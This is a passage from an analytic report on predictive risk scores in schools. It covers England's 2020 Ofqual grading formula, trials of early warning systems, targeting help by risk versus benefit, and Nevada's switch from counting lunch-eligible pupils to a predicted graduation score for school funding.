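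Feedback may be slower in practice, since a system like Wisconsin's is trained on several older cohorts at once. It is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how pupils in a basic class would have done in an ordinary one. A district could find out by randomly assigning pupils near the threshold to one class or the other.

### England's 2020 exam grades

A school's past results can also directly limit its current pupils. This happened in England after the government cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities rely heavily on A-level grades to choose students.

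The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to give each pupil a grade in each subject and to rank the pupils within each grade. The teachers' grades were far higher than usual. They would have put 37.7% of A-level entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the formula that the regulator used to bring them into line. For each grade in each subject at each school, the predicted share of pupils with that grade or better was

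c + r × (q − p)

Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who reached that grade in the previous three years. For A levels, *q* is the share expected to reach it this year, given the pupils' GCSE results and the usual national relationship between GCSEs and A levels. The term *p* is the same estimate for the school's earlier pupils. The term *r* reduces the adjustment if some pupils' GCSE records are missing.

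In Ofqual's worked example, a school has 35 pupils taking a subject. In earlier years, 42.7% of its pupils got a B or better. Predictions based on GCSE results are 43.7% for this year's pupils and 38.3% for the earlier ones, a difference of 5.4 percentage points. With *r* at 0.89, the school's prediction is 42.7 + 0.89 × 5.4, or 47.5%, which is 16.6 pupils. The 17 pupils whom teachers ranked highest get a B or better.

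The same formula predicts that 96.9% will get at least an E, the lowest pass. That is 34 pupils, so the one ranked last fails, whatever grade the teachers gave. (A final national adjustment could still move pupils close to a grade boundary.)

The formula gave little room to a pupil who did much better than earlier pupils at the same school. Suppose a school enters 30 pupils a year, and none has got an A or the top grade, A-star, in three years. This year's pupils have the same GCSE results as earlier pupils, except that one is in the top tenth nationally instead of near the middle. In the table that Ofqual used to illustrate the method, 78.6% of pupils in the top tenth got at least an A and 36.1% got an A-star, compared with 6.7% and 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. With complete records, the formula predicts 0.72 of a pupil at A or above and 0.36 at A-star, which round to one A and no A-star.

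Outstanding GCSE results could raise the school's grade limit. But a pupil whose GCSE results matched those of earlier pupils could get no more than a B, even if that pupil had improved greatly since and the teachers ranked them first.

The formula didn't include SES, school type or location, but Ofqual noted that a school's earlier results would indirectly reflect its pupils' backgrounds. Those results were therefore a proxy for SES, and poor teaching or a lack of resources at a school in 2017 could lower the grade of a pupil who took the course there in 2020.

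#### Why small classes escaped

Past results are an unreliable guide when only a few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of this year's entries and the total entries of earlier years, an average that stays closer to the smaller number. If this figure was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades. Between 5 and 15, the formula was given more weight as the figure rose, and above 15 only the formula was used.

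A subject with three pupils a year had nine from the three earlier years, which gave a harmonic mean of 4.5, so the teachers' grades stood. With eight pupils a year the mean was 12, and the teachers' grades had a weight of 30%. With ten pupils a year the mean was 15, and the teachers' grades had no weight.

Teachers' grades were generous, so the rule that let small classes keep them favoured subjects where such classes were common. About 70% of the schools and colleges offering German had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8% of those offering psychology. The share of entries at A or above rose by 13.3 percentage points in German and 0.5 points in psychology. Ofqual could have lowered grades in larger classes to keep national results steady, but it decided this would be unfair to pupils in those classes.

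Small classes were especially common in independent (fee-paying) schools. The changes in results since 2019 differed by type of school:

| School type | A or above in 2019 | A or above in 2020 | Change at A or above | Change at C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 points | +2.3 points |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 points | +2.5 points |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 points | +1.9 points |
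| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 points | +0.2 points |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |

The share of top grades rose by far the most in percentage points at independent schools. Relative to 2019, though, it rose by about a tenth at both independent schools and comprehensives, and comprehensives gained slightly more at C or above. Colleges gained almost nothing by either measure, probably because they often have large classes.

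#### The charge of class bias

Critics also said the formula lowered poorer pupils' grades more than richer pupils' grades. It lowered about 39% of teachers' A-level grades and raised about 2%. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divides pupils into thirds by SES, measured by an index of child poverty in their neighbourhood, and compares the reductions. The share of entries at C or above fell by 10.4 percentage points for the poorest third and 8.3 points for the richest. At A or above, it fell by 10.4 points for the poorest third and 11.4 for the richest. Schools Week's *Exams 2020 no evidence poorer pupils disadvantaged concludes Ofqual* reports that the results-day report included the larger cut for poorer pupils at C or above, and that Ofqual later pointed out the opposite pattern at A or above.

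Neither comparison is conclusive, because a large cut can mean either that the formula lowered grades too much or that teachers had set them too high. Ofqual cites research suggesting that teachers overestimate disadvantaged pupils' grades more than others'. Teachers also had more room to overestimate how many disadvantaged pupils would get a C or above, because most richer pupils would have reached that grade anyway.

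Earlier exam results are a better basis for comparison. In *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level*, Ofqual researchers Lee, Stringer and Zanini (2020) checked whether the formula had changed the gaps between groups. The table shows these gaps in percentage points. "Final" means the grades pupils kept after Ofqual withdrew the formula's results.

| A-level gap | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 formula | 2020 final |
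|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest and poorest thirds, A or above | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Richest and poorest thirds, C or above | 7.1 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| Not on free school meals and on them, A or above | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| Not on free school meals and on them, C or above | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 4.4 |

The formula narrowed the gap slightly at both grades by the neighbourhood measure, but widened it by one point at A or above by the free school meals measure. Some of the widening may reflect a real difference between year groups, since the average GCSE results of pupils on free meals had fallen slightly while those of other pupils had not. The formula didn't hold back high-achieving poorer pupils as a group. Among pupils with GCSE results in the top third, the share of entries at A or above rose from 44.8% to 48.7% for the poorest and from 52.1% to 55.8% for the richest.

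These figures are good evidence that the formula didn't greatly widen the overall gap between richer and poorer pupils. They are less informative about private schools, because SES was unknown for about 16% of A-level entries. Most of the GCSE entries with missing background data came from independent schools, but the researchers found it harder to say whose data was missing at A level.

The averages also don't show whether the formula is fair to an able pupil at a school with weak results. If it gave that pupil a B instead of a deserved A, and gave another poor pupil an undeserved A, the gap would stay the same. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, predictions for A-level biology were less accurate at schools with lower past results. Ofqual said this did not put those schools at a disadvantage, since predictions were not too high or too low on average. That is true of the schools, but some of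 their pupils would still have received grades that were too low. Ofqual found that more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the real result in 51 of the 55 A-level subjects tested, but a pupil can lose a university place by a single grade.

In an ordinary year, each pupil can do better in an exam than their school's past results would suggest. Ofqual's formula took that chance away from most pupils in larger classes, while keeping the gap between groups roughly as it was. Ofqual did not count this as a failure in its analysis, because its aim was to avoid widening existing gaps.

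#### The withdrawal

Scotland had used its own method to lower 124,564 results by one grade. On 11 August it went back to teachers' estimates wherever these were higher. Two days later, pupils in England received A-level grades set by the formula. The government had promised appeals based on mock exams, and pupils could sit real exams in the autumn, but this did not satisfy the public. On 17 August, Ofqual announced that every pupil would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's. GCSE pupils received their results on that basis three days later.

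The decision removed the limit that a school's history had placed on its pupils. The gap between the richest and poorest thirds of pupils fell to 4.1 points at C or above but rose to 8.4 at A or above. Teachers' generous grading had raised many poorer pupils to a C or above, while more of the richer pupils were close enough to an A to benefit there. Ofqual's later review, *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), again concluded that pupils from poorer families had been treated fairly. Ofqual had designed the formula and produced both reviews, although the detailed tables let readers check much of the reasoning.

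### Whether labels lower expectations

A risk score can also harm pupils even when the school doesn't formally sort them. A teacher who expects less of a pupil because of the score may set easier work or recommend a less demanding course, and a pupil who sees the score may stop trying.

Mia Townsend, one of the Wisconsin students who objected to the state's dropout labels, described something similar in The Markup. Her grades had fluctuated during a difficult year, and her counsellor wouldn't recommend her for Advanced Placement courses. Her parents and her friend Maurice Newton encouraged her to apply anyway, and she came to enjoy the two courses she took. Townsend attributes the advice to her grades and doesn't mention a risk score. Her account shows how discouragement can keep pupils out of a course, but staff can discourage pupils without using a predictive model.

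The best recent experiment, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), studied admissions staff at a selective American university, using 19,545 applications. The researchers trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different past data, and each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10. The scores differed for 73% of applicants, by about two points on average. For each application, staff saw the score from one randomly chosen model.

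When staff saw the higher score, an applicant's chance of admission rose by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that random variation could easily explain. The result was similar for applicants who were the first in their families to attend college. This suggests that staff weren't simply following the scores. But only about 4% of the applicants with differing scores got in, so even a small change could matter. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 1.1, and a rise of 1.1 points would increase an applicant's chances by more than a quarter.

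Every application also carried a score, so the experiment can't show what would happen if staff saw no scores. Admissions staff had essays, references and school records to consider, whereas a counsellor with a long list of names and coloured labels may rely more on the labels.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite a study of judges in Virginia who gave longer sentences when risk scores were higher but were lenient towards young defendants with high scores. In a trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, about two-thirds of advisers' interventions seemed to draw on information that the algorithm didn't have.

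Direct evidence about teachers is scarce, partly because of how researchers design trials. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that education trials usually randomise students or classes, even when the tool is meant to change the decisions of teachers or counsellors. If a teacher sees scores for only half a class, the scores may also change how the teacher treats the other half, in which case comparing the two halves will understate or overstate the effect.

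Students may not believe a label. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes an experiment in which students received random pass or fail predictions that they thought came from AI. They doubted the system more when a prediction conflicted with their view of themselves. These doubts could protect some students from a discouraging label, but the findings described are about whether the predictions seemed fair, not about students' later work.

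Older research on teachers' expectations found real but mostly small effects. In the best-known experiment, published in 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian elementary school that certain pupils, whom they had chosen at random, were about to make great progress. Those pupils gained more on an intelligence test than the other pupils, mainly in the first two grades. Stephen Raudenbush's 1984 review of 18 such experiments put the average effect at about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that such effects usually fade, but may be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups.

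That average may not apply to risk labels, for two reasons. The classic experiments raised teachers' expectations, whereas a risk label may lower them. Raudenbush found larger effects when teachers hardly knew the pupils, and teachers often receive early warning scores at that stage, as they did for Wisconsin's new ninth graders.

Labels can also affect pupils' plans. John Papay, Richard Murnane and John Willett compared Massachusetts pupils whose state test scores fell just above or just below the line between two performance labels. Low-income pupils in cities were more likely to go to college if they got the better label. Small average effects on test results can therefore occur alongside larger effects on particular decisions, especially for poorer pupils.

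### Course advice and policing

A college can use risk scores to steer students as well as to support them. If a student's predicted chance of graduating is lower in engineering than in another subject, an adviser may suggest switching. This could save some students from failing, but it could also direct poorer students away from demanding, well-paid fields because earlier poor students had struggled there without enough help. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) calls this "algorithmic tracking" and recommends testing whether suggestions differ between groups after allowing for legitimate factors. This test would miss the problem if the factors treated as legitimate included grades that already reflected unequal treatment.

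In 2021 Todd Feathers reported on advising software from the company EAB that many American universities used. University documents showed that several of them included race among the predictors. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the software rated Black women as high risk 2.8 times as often as White women, and Black men 3.9 times as often as White men. Critics feared that advisers would push these students towards easier subjects. The documents do not show how often advisers acted on the scores or whether low-income students received different advice.

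The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used school records to keep a list of children it considered at risk of becoming criminals. According to the office's manual, the signs included poor grades, absences and having suffered abuse. The list had about 420 names, and the children and their parents didn't know about it. The sheriff's office said it used the list to offer mentoring and other help.

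Ordinary early warning systems use many of the same records, but there a D or a run of absences might lead to a meeting with a counsellor. On a police list, the same grade or absences could lead officers to watch a child more closely. Officers may then record minor offences that they would not have noticed in other children, which would make the original prediction look correct.

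## Whether a high risk score shows who should get help

Schools that use predictions to support pupils usually start with those who have the highest risk scores. These pupils may not be the ones who should get help first, because a risk score doesn't show how hard a pupil's circumstances are or whether the help on offer would make any difference.

### Risk, need and benefit

Risk is the chance of the bad outcome, need is how badly off a pupil is, and benefit is how much the pupil would gain from the help on offer. Suppose the bad outcome is graduating late and the help is maths tutoring. Anna is at high risk because she is about to spend a year abroad and will almost certainly graduate late, but her family is comfortable and tutoring wouldn't bring the date forward. Ben is in need because he lives in temporary housing, but he is top of his maths class and will graduate on time with or without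 a tutor. Carla would benefit because tutoring would raise her maths grade from a C to an A, but she is well off and will graduate on time.

If the goal is graduation and not marks, a pupil's benefit is the risk without help minus the risk with it. Benefit can then never exceed risk, so a pupil with a 4% risk can gain at most 4 percentage points. This is a good reason to pass over pupils with very low scores. But a high risk only leaves room for a gain, as in this invented district with 100 places on a mentoring programme:

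| Pupils | Risk without mentoring | Risk with mentoring | Extra graduates if all 100 get a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who miss school to care for relatives | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| 100 who are behind in two subjects | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| 100 with no recorded problems | 5% | 4% | 1 |

If the district ranks pupils by risk, the carers get every place and two more pupils graduate, whereas 12 more would graduate if the places went to the pupils who are behind in two subjects. The district may still want to put the carers first because they are worse off, but then mentoring is the wrong thing to offer, and help with care at home might do more for them.

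Ordinary school records can't show how much a pupil gains from help, because each pupil either gets it or doesn't. To estimate the gain, researchers have to compare similar pupils with and without help, ideally in a randomised trial. A model that relies heavily on socio-economic status may direct help towards pupils in need, but that doesn't make the help more likely to work.

### If a flag brings only support

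One defence of relying heavily on SES is that it does no harm when a flag leads only to an offer of support, which pupils who don't need it can turn down. If the model flags too many poor pupils, the school loses some staff time and a few poor pupils get more attention than they need. Someone who objects to using SES in admissions could therefore accept using it to decide who is offered support.

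The argument assumes that the school has help to give, that the help works, that being flagged carries no stigma and that pupils who are not flagged lose little. Trials of early warning systems provide evidence mainly on the first two assumptions.

### Whether schools have help that works

Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017), in *Getting students on track for graduation*, randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to adopt an early warning system in 2014–15 or to wait a year. The schools had 37,671 pupils in their first or second year. After one year, the results were:

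| | Schools with the system | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Chronically absent | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Suspended | 9% | 9% |
| Too few credits to graduate on time | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and course failure were statistically significant. The trial ended too early to show whether more pupils graduated.

It is unclear why absence and course failure fell, since schools with the system didn't offer more help than the others, or different kinds. Most of them hardly used the system as intended. REL Midwest's *Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System*, a summary of the trial, reports that only two schools carried out the full model at a moderate or high level and that eight dropped it during the year. Staff may have offered their existing help to different pupils, or paid more attention to absences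 and failing marks. The trial suggests that adopting a prediction system doesn't by itself give a school more help to offer.

*Overview and Evaluation of an Early Warning Indicator and Intervention System* (Davis and Mac Iver, 2022) describes another trial, in which 20 of 41 schools with low graduation rates got a half-time coach who monitored ninth graders' records and organised help. Chronic absence was slightly lower in the schools with a coach after statistical adjustment, although the unadjusted rates were almost identical (16.5% and 16.6%). The programme had no significant effect on passing courses. The coach and outside support cost about $44,000 per school per year, according to a review by the US government's Institute of Education Sciences.

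The comparison schools could already see the state's early warning data, so this trial tested the coaching more than the predictions. Coaches also varied in what they did, and only nine met the standard of a team meeting every two weeks. Attendance and marks were better where coaches did more, but that may be because well-run schools found it easier to carry out the programme.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee better outcomes either. *Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak, Cornelisz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment at a large Dutch university that tested a system giving counsellors information about each student's risk. The system identified at-risk students accurately, but dropout didn't fall and marks didn't improve.

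Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment* comes closest to a test of choosing students by SES alone. Students qualified if they had a low income or were the first in their families to attend college. Eleven American universities gave about half of the 10,037 students an additional adviser, who helped them plan their degrees and responded to alerts from a prediction system. After six years, 70% of each group had graduated.

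The results differed between universities. At Georgia State, the graduation rate was seven percentage points higher among students with the extra adviser. At the University of California, Riverside, students with the extra adviser were five points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled. Georgia State's gain may be due to longer support, because it continued the programme for six years while the others stopped after three. Chance may also have contributed. Ithaka S+R tested the 11 universities separately at a 10% significance level, at which about one in ten comparisons looks significant even when a programme has no effect.

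*Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* (2026) evaluates a well-established support programme in two disadvantaged urban districts. The programme had a small and statistically insignificant effect on graduation among 2,528 pupils. Results varied by site and over time, and so did the timing and quality of the help.

*Early warning systems for attendance*, by the Washington State research institute WSIPP, combines the two American school trials with a study of a Florida district. WSIPP updated the literature review in March 2026. None of the four effect estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. The analysis estimates that the systems produce $0.39 in benefits for every dollar spent, with a 20% chance that the benefits exceed the costs. This counts only the financial value of better attendance, so the true return would be higher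 if the systems also helped pupils in other ways.

Some schools report much larger improvements. *This Intervention Cut Course Failures by a Third. How It Works* (Peetz Stephens, 2025) describes more than 50 schools that reorganised their support around relationships with pupils. Over two years, course failures fell by 32% and chronic absence by 28%. But these are changes over time, and chronic absence was already falling nationally from its 2021–22 peak, so some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway.

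Most of these trials can't separate the value of the predictions from the value of the support. *Early Warning Systems for dropout prevention* (Adelman, Haimovich and Vazquez, 2019) registers a design for 4,000 primary schools in Guatemala that can. One group of schools gets training, and another gets the same training plus a list of at-risk pupils. Any difference in dropout between the two groups measures what the list adds.

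### Which pupils gain from a flag

The Florida study in WSIPP's analysis is Yusuf Canbolat's study of attendance flags, mentioned earlier. Harvard CEPR's *Do Early Warning Systems Work?* identifies the district as Pasco County, where the sheriff's office also used school records for its list of possible future criminals. This makes it hard to assume that risk data will be used only to support pupils.

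The district's system marks pupils as "off track" at 18 absences and prompts staff to contact their families. Canbolat compared pupils just above and below this threshold. The flag reduced chronic absence among better-off pupils by 1.3 percentage points, or 22%, according to CEEP's *Early Warning for Whom?* (2024). Harvard CEPR reports a larger fall, from 5.9% to 4.0%. Both sources report no significant effect for disadvantaged pupils, although a small one could have gone undetected.

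Yet KQED reported that four out of five "off track" pupils came from low-income families. Teachers and social workers told Canbolat that these pupils missed school because of unstable housing, illness in the family or younger siblings who needed care. A call home about the importance of attendance doesn't solve these problems. Giving SES more weight in this system would have increased the share of flags going to low-income pupils, who didn't measurably gain from them.

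An Australian trial found a similar mismatch between risk and benefit. In 2024, Curtin University contacted first-year students who rarely used its online learning platform. ACSES's *The impact of academically at-risk student management practices* reports that more medium-risk students then withdrew from courses they were likely to fail, in time to avoid the fees. There was no such increase among high-risk students, although staff phoned them as well as sending messages. Neither group's marks improved significantly. The high-risk students had used the platform fewer than ten times in the first two weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *Beyond saving* (2025), so many of them may already have stopped paying attention to the university.

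Sometimes the pupils at highest risk do benefit most from help. *Does intensive coaching reduce school dropout?* describes a randomised trial in which students aged 16–20 got help with their studies, personal problems and internships. One year of coaching cut dropout from 17% to 10%, and students with a high predicted risk gained most. This coaching is far more intensive than a phone call, which may be why it worked for students with more serious problems. A school that can offer only light support might do better to give it to pupils at moderate risk and find more intensive support for those at high risk.

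### The comparison around Wisconsin's threshold

Wisconsin's dropout system provides a natural experiment because pupils with almost identical scores could get different labels. A pupil whose score plus margin of error came to 78.4 was labelled high risk, while a practically identical pupil at 78.6 was not. If pupils just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it, the label and whatever followed it are the likely reason.

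Perdomo and colleagues studied the 1,888 pupils whose scores were within one point of the threshold, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. They fitted a line to graduation rates on each side of the threshold and measured the gap between the lines there. Pupils on either side had similar attendance and backgrounds, and scores didn't cluster on one side, as they might have if someone had adjusted them to change pupils' labels.

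The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or slight harm. The width of the interval implies that the true effect would have to be nearly 10 points for a study this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Few school programmes have an effect that large, so the lack of a significant result doesn't show that the label was useless.

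The estimate also depends on which pupils are compared. With all 3,461 pupils within two points of the threshold, it falls to 2.4 points (interval −2.5 to 7.3). Of the 1,888 pupils in the original comparison, 1,476 were on free or reduced-price lunch, and the estimate for them is 2.8 points (−5 to 10.6). Since the overall estimate was 4.8, the gain for the other pupils would be very roughly 12 points. That would match the pattern in Pasco County, but there were only about 400 of these other pupils, so the difference between the groups could easily be chance.

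This comparison measures only the effect of getting a high-risk label instead of a moderate one for pupils close to the threshold, not the system's effect on pupils with much lower scores. In a second test, Perdomo and colleagues added the system's scores and labels to a new model and found that its predictions of who graduated did not improve. This suggests that the labels had little effect, but the test assumes that yearly changes in the system's model were close to random. The version they presented at a conference in June 2025 draws the same conclusions.

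### What a label or a missed place can cost

The threshold comparison also gives some evidence about stigma, because it measures the label's good and bad effects together. The interval makes an average loss of more than about two percentage points unlikely near the threshold. This result is less reassuring for systems that show pupils their scores, since the Wisconsin pupils who criticised the labels hadn't known about them at school. One of them, Kennise Perry, told The Markup that she had probably counted as high risk and had succeeded because people gave her a second chance. She thought labelling pupils denied them that chance. If she is right, a label may do harm mainly where no help comes with it.

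Assuming that unflagged pupils lose little conflicts with assuming that the help works. If a year of coaching lowers a pupil's risk of dropping out by seven points, a pupil who doesn't get a place misses that reduction. When places are limited, flagging pupils who don't need help therefore harms pupils who need it and miss out. A model that relies heavily on SES can cause this harm even if it is meant to favour poor pupils. Where a school gives every pupil free meals, its better-off pupils can look poor in the data, and the model may rank them above pupils at other schools who are actually poor.

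The defence therefore works only if the school can help every pupil it flags without discouraging them. If the help has no effect, pupils who aren't flagged lose nothing, but the school has no reason to run the system.

### Choosing schools instead of pupils

Perdomo and colleagues propose choosing whole schools or districts for extra help. To test this, they trained two models on data from about 160,000 Wisconsin eighth graders and tried them on another 40,000. One used every available predictor, including each pupil's attendance, test scores, race and lunch status. The other used only school and district data, such as the average test scores of a pupil's year group, local incomes and spending per pupil.

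Perdomo and colleagues then took the riskiest 11% of pupils according to each model, the same share that Wisconsin labelled high-risk. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the school and district model's group. They argue that this difference doesn't matter for targeting help. If a programme raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any pupil who isn't already almost certain to graduate, it will work equally well for either group. With 4,400 places (11% of 40,000 pupils), it would lead to 220 extra graduates whichever model was used.

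The conclusion depends on that assumption about benefit. The full model's list contains about 1,700 pupils who won't graduate on time, and the school-based list about 1,400. If the programme instead prevents one in eight failures, using the full model's list leads to about 215 extra graduates, compared with about 176 for the school-based list. Intensive coaching, which helped high-risk students most, may work more like this. But the pupils on the school-based list also had better attendance (91% against 88%) and higher test scores. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that these pupils may be closer to graduating and respond better to help, so the school-based list could be better.

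School data predict so well in Wisconsin because rich and poor pupils tend to attend different schools. Suppose 20% of poor pupils and 6% of others fail to graduate on time. If one school has 90 poor pupils out of 100 and another has 10, their expected failure rates are 18.6% and 7.4%, so knowing which school a pupil attends helps a lot in estimating the pupil's risk. If each school has 50 poor pupils, both rates are 13%, and knowing the school doesn't help.

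In Wisconsin, five of the more than 500 high schools account for 10% of all pupils who leave without a diploma. Over 90% of the pupils at those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunch. Even the model that used data on individual pupils predicted nearly the same chance of graduating for most pupils at the same school.

The segregation is far from complete, though. 37.5% of pupils qualified for free or reduced-price lunch, so guessing that no pupil did would be wrong 37.5% of the time. A model using only school and district data was still wrong for 28% of pupils. Individual data raised the AUC by about 0.08, which is a bigger improvement in ranking pupils than the small gap between 61% and 68% suggests.

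The main drawback of the school-based approach is that it misses struggling pupils at successful schools. In the test, 10% of pupils, or about 4,000, weren't on the school-based list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. That is almost as many pupils as the list would help. A poor pupil at a mostly well-off school could easily be one of them. Perdomo and colleagues reply that staff at such schools are more likely to have time for the few pupils who struggle. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

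Targeting schools requires no individual risk labels, and it suits measures such as smaller classes or better buildings, which a school can't provide for one pupil at a time. Perdomo told García Mathewson that it also gives officials a more actionable way to raise graduation rates. According to the study, the results may apply to similar Midwestern states such as Minnesota and Illinois, but places with a very different population and geography, such as New York City, would need their own analysis. Other states could repeat the test by training both models on their own records.

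### Better predictions or more places

A school system with some money to spend can improve its predictions or help more pupils. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, work out when each is the better choice. They judge a system by the share of the worst-off people it finds:

share found = (share of everyone who is both worst-off and selected) / (share of everyone who is worst-off)

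The prediction-access ratio is the gain from more places divided by the gain from better predictions. If the ratio is 2, extra places are the better choice as long as they cost less than twice as much as the improvement in prediction.

In their basic model, results and prediction errors follow bell curves. The quality of the predictions is measured by R², the share of the variation in results that they account for. Suppose a district wants to find the fifth of pupils with the worst results. Applying the model gives these figures:

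| R² | Places, as a share of pupils | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 44% |
| 0.35 | 20% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 58% |

With better predictions, the district finds another 5.5% of the worst-off fifth (before rounding). With more places, it finds another 14%, about 2.5 times as many. This ratio would change if the district compared other amounts of improvement, so it is useful only alongside the actual costs.

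Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues show that a small increase in places helps more than an equal increase in R² when predictions are moderately good and the number of places doesn't exceed the number of people the programme aims to find. Better predictions matter more when the existing ones explain almost nothing, or when they are nearly perfect and there are just enough places for those people.

How useful socio-economic status (SES) is as a predictor depends on what else a school knows. SES accounts for about 12% of the variation in PISA science scores. In a model with that relationship, choosing a fifth of pupils at random would find 20% of the lowest-scoring fifth, while choosing the fifth with the lowest SES would find about 35%. That is a large improvement for a school with no other information. If the school already has marks and attendance, adding SES usually improves predictions much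 less, and the money spent on adding it might reach more pupils if it paid for extra support places.

These calculations assume that false alarms do no harm, and they count the pupils a system finds, not the pupils it helps. If a programme doesn't work, putting more pupils in it doesn't benefit them, whichever method the district uses to find them.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested their approach on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model had an R² of only 0.15. With places for 10% of jobseekers, it identified 28% of those who would be out of work for more than a year, and with places for 25% it identified 56%. Identifying three-quarters of them would have required places for about 40% of jobseekers. A simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper identified only 1–8% fewer than the complex model, and a few more places would have made up the difference. A school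 choosing between a complex model and a checklist could likewise work out how many extra pupils it would have to help for the checklist to reach as many of those at risk.

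## Nevada's replacement of family income with a predicted risk score

In 2023, Nevada changed which pupils bring their schools extra money and cut their number by more than three-quarters. It stopped counting children on free or reduced-price lunch and began using a machine-learning model to predict who won't graduate on time. Family income, which had decided which pupils counted as needy, became one of about 70 predictors.

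### From the lunch count to the lowest fifth

Under a funding plan passed in 2019, Nevada pays a base amount for every pupil and adds a percentage for English learners, gifted pupils and pupils "at risk". At first, pupils counted as at risk if they qualified for free or reduced-price lunch. Lieberman (2024), in *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding*, reports that 288,000 pupils did so in 2022–23, nearly 60% of the total. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada's new education funding formula 'a huge stride' but funding needs persist* gives a figure of more than 240,000. According to slides from the Nevada Department of Education, the old definition already left out English learners and pupils with disabilities, whom the state funds separately.

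In 2023 the legislature changed the definition of an at-risk pupil. Under *Nevada Revised Statutes 387.1211*, at-risk pupils are the 20 percent who most need extra help to graduate. The State Board of Education chooses how to measure this need. It may consider economic disadvantage, the risk of dropping out or poor academic results, but it doesn't have to.

The state adopted the GRAD score from Infinite Campus, whose software all Nevada districts use for pupil records. The score runs from 50 to 150. As in Wisconsin, a higher number means a better chance of graduating. The inputs include test scores, attendance, behaviour, household size and how often pupils and parents log in to the school's online platform. The company retrains the model about once a year, and a pupil's score can change daily.

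Around 1 October each year, the education department calculates the cutoff score for the lowest-scoring fifth of pupils statewide. The cutoff in the first count was 72. A fifth of Nevada's 485,000 pupils would be 97,000, but schools received at-risk money for only about 63,000. The rest were English learners or in special education, and a school can't collect at-risk money on top of the funding for those groups.

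Schools receive an extra 0.35 of the base amount for each funded pupil, which came to $3,294 in fiscal year 2025, when the base was $9,414. The October count determines funding for the following school year, by which time some of the pupils have left. One charter school leader told the state's funding commission that only three of his 800 pupils had qualified, and all three had already graduated.

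### Which pupils the score flags

Tanner, Krausen and colleagues (2025) evaluated the score for the research organisation WestEd in *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*. In 2023–24 the score flagged 46% of Black pupils, 23% of Hispanic pupils, 9% of White pupils and 4% of Asian pupils. It flagged 24% of boys and 17% of girls.

Race and sex were still inputs at that time. According to Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*, the company later removed them, so the rates may have changed. A high flag rate is an advantage here because flags bring money to schools. Unlike Perdomo and colleagues' Wisconsin study, the evaluation doesn't compare the graduation rates of Black and White pupils with the same score, so it can't show whether the score is fair to Black pupils.

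The flags still follow poverty closely. Of the flagged pupils, 74% were directly certified for free meals through a benefit programme, compared with 42% of all pupils. Since the score flags 20% of pupils, the share of directly certified pupils it flags is

0.20 × 0.74 / 0.42 = 0.35

The same calculation for other pupils gives 0.20 × 0.26 / 0.58, or 9%. A directly certified pupil is therefore about four times as likely as another pupil to get a flag, but about 65% of directly certified pupils don't get one.

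In reading and writing tests, 60% of flagged pupils scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 26% of other pupils. This supports the model less than it seems to, because the model's inputs include earlier test scores. Tanner and colleagues didn't check whether flagged pupils failed to graduate, and they explicitly assume that the score is accurate when they argue that it is precise.

The company told Nevada that its predictions are right about 95% of the time. Roughly 19% of Nevada's pupils don't graduate on time. For the state's flags to be right for about 95% of all pupils, about 17% of pupils would have to be flagged and then not graduate on time, so 85% of flags would be correct. In Wisconsin, only about 30% of high-risk labels were correct. The company may have measured accuracy at another threshold or only among older pupils. Its founder acknowledged that the model predicts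 better for a ninth grader with a long record than for a third grader, but Nevada applies one cutoff to every grade.

### Spreading the money less thinly

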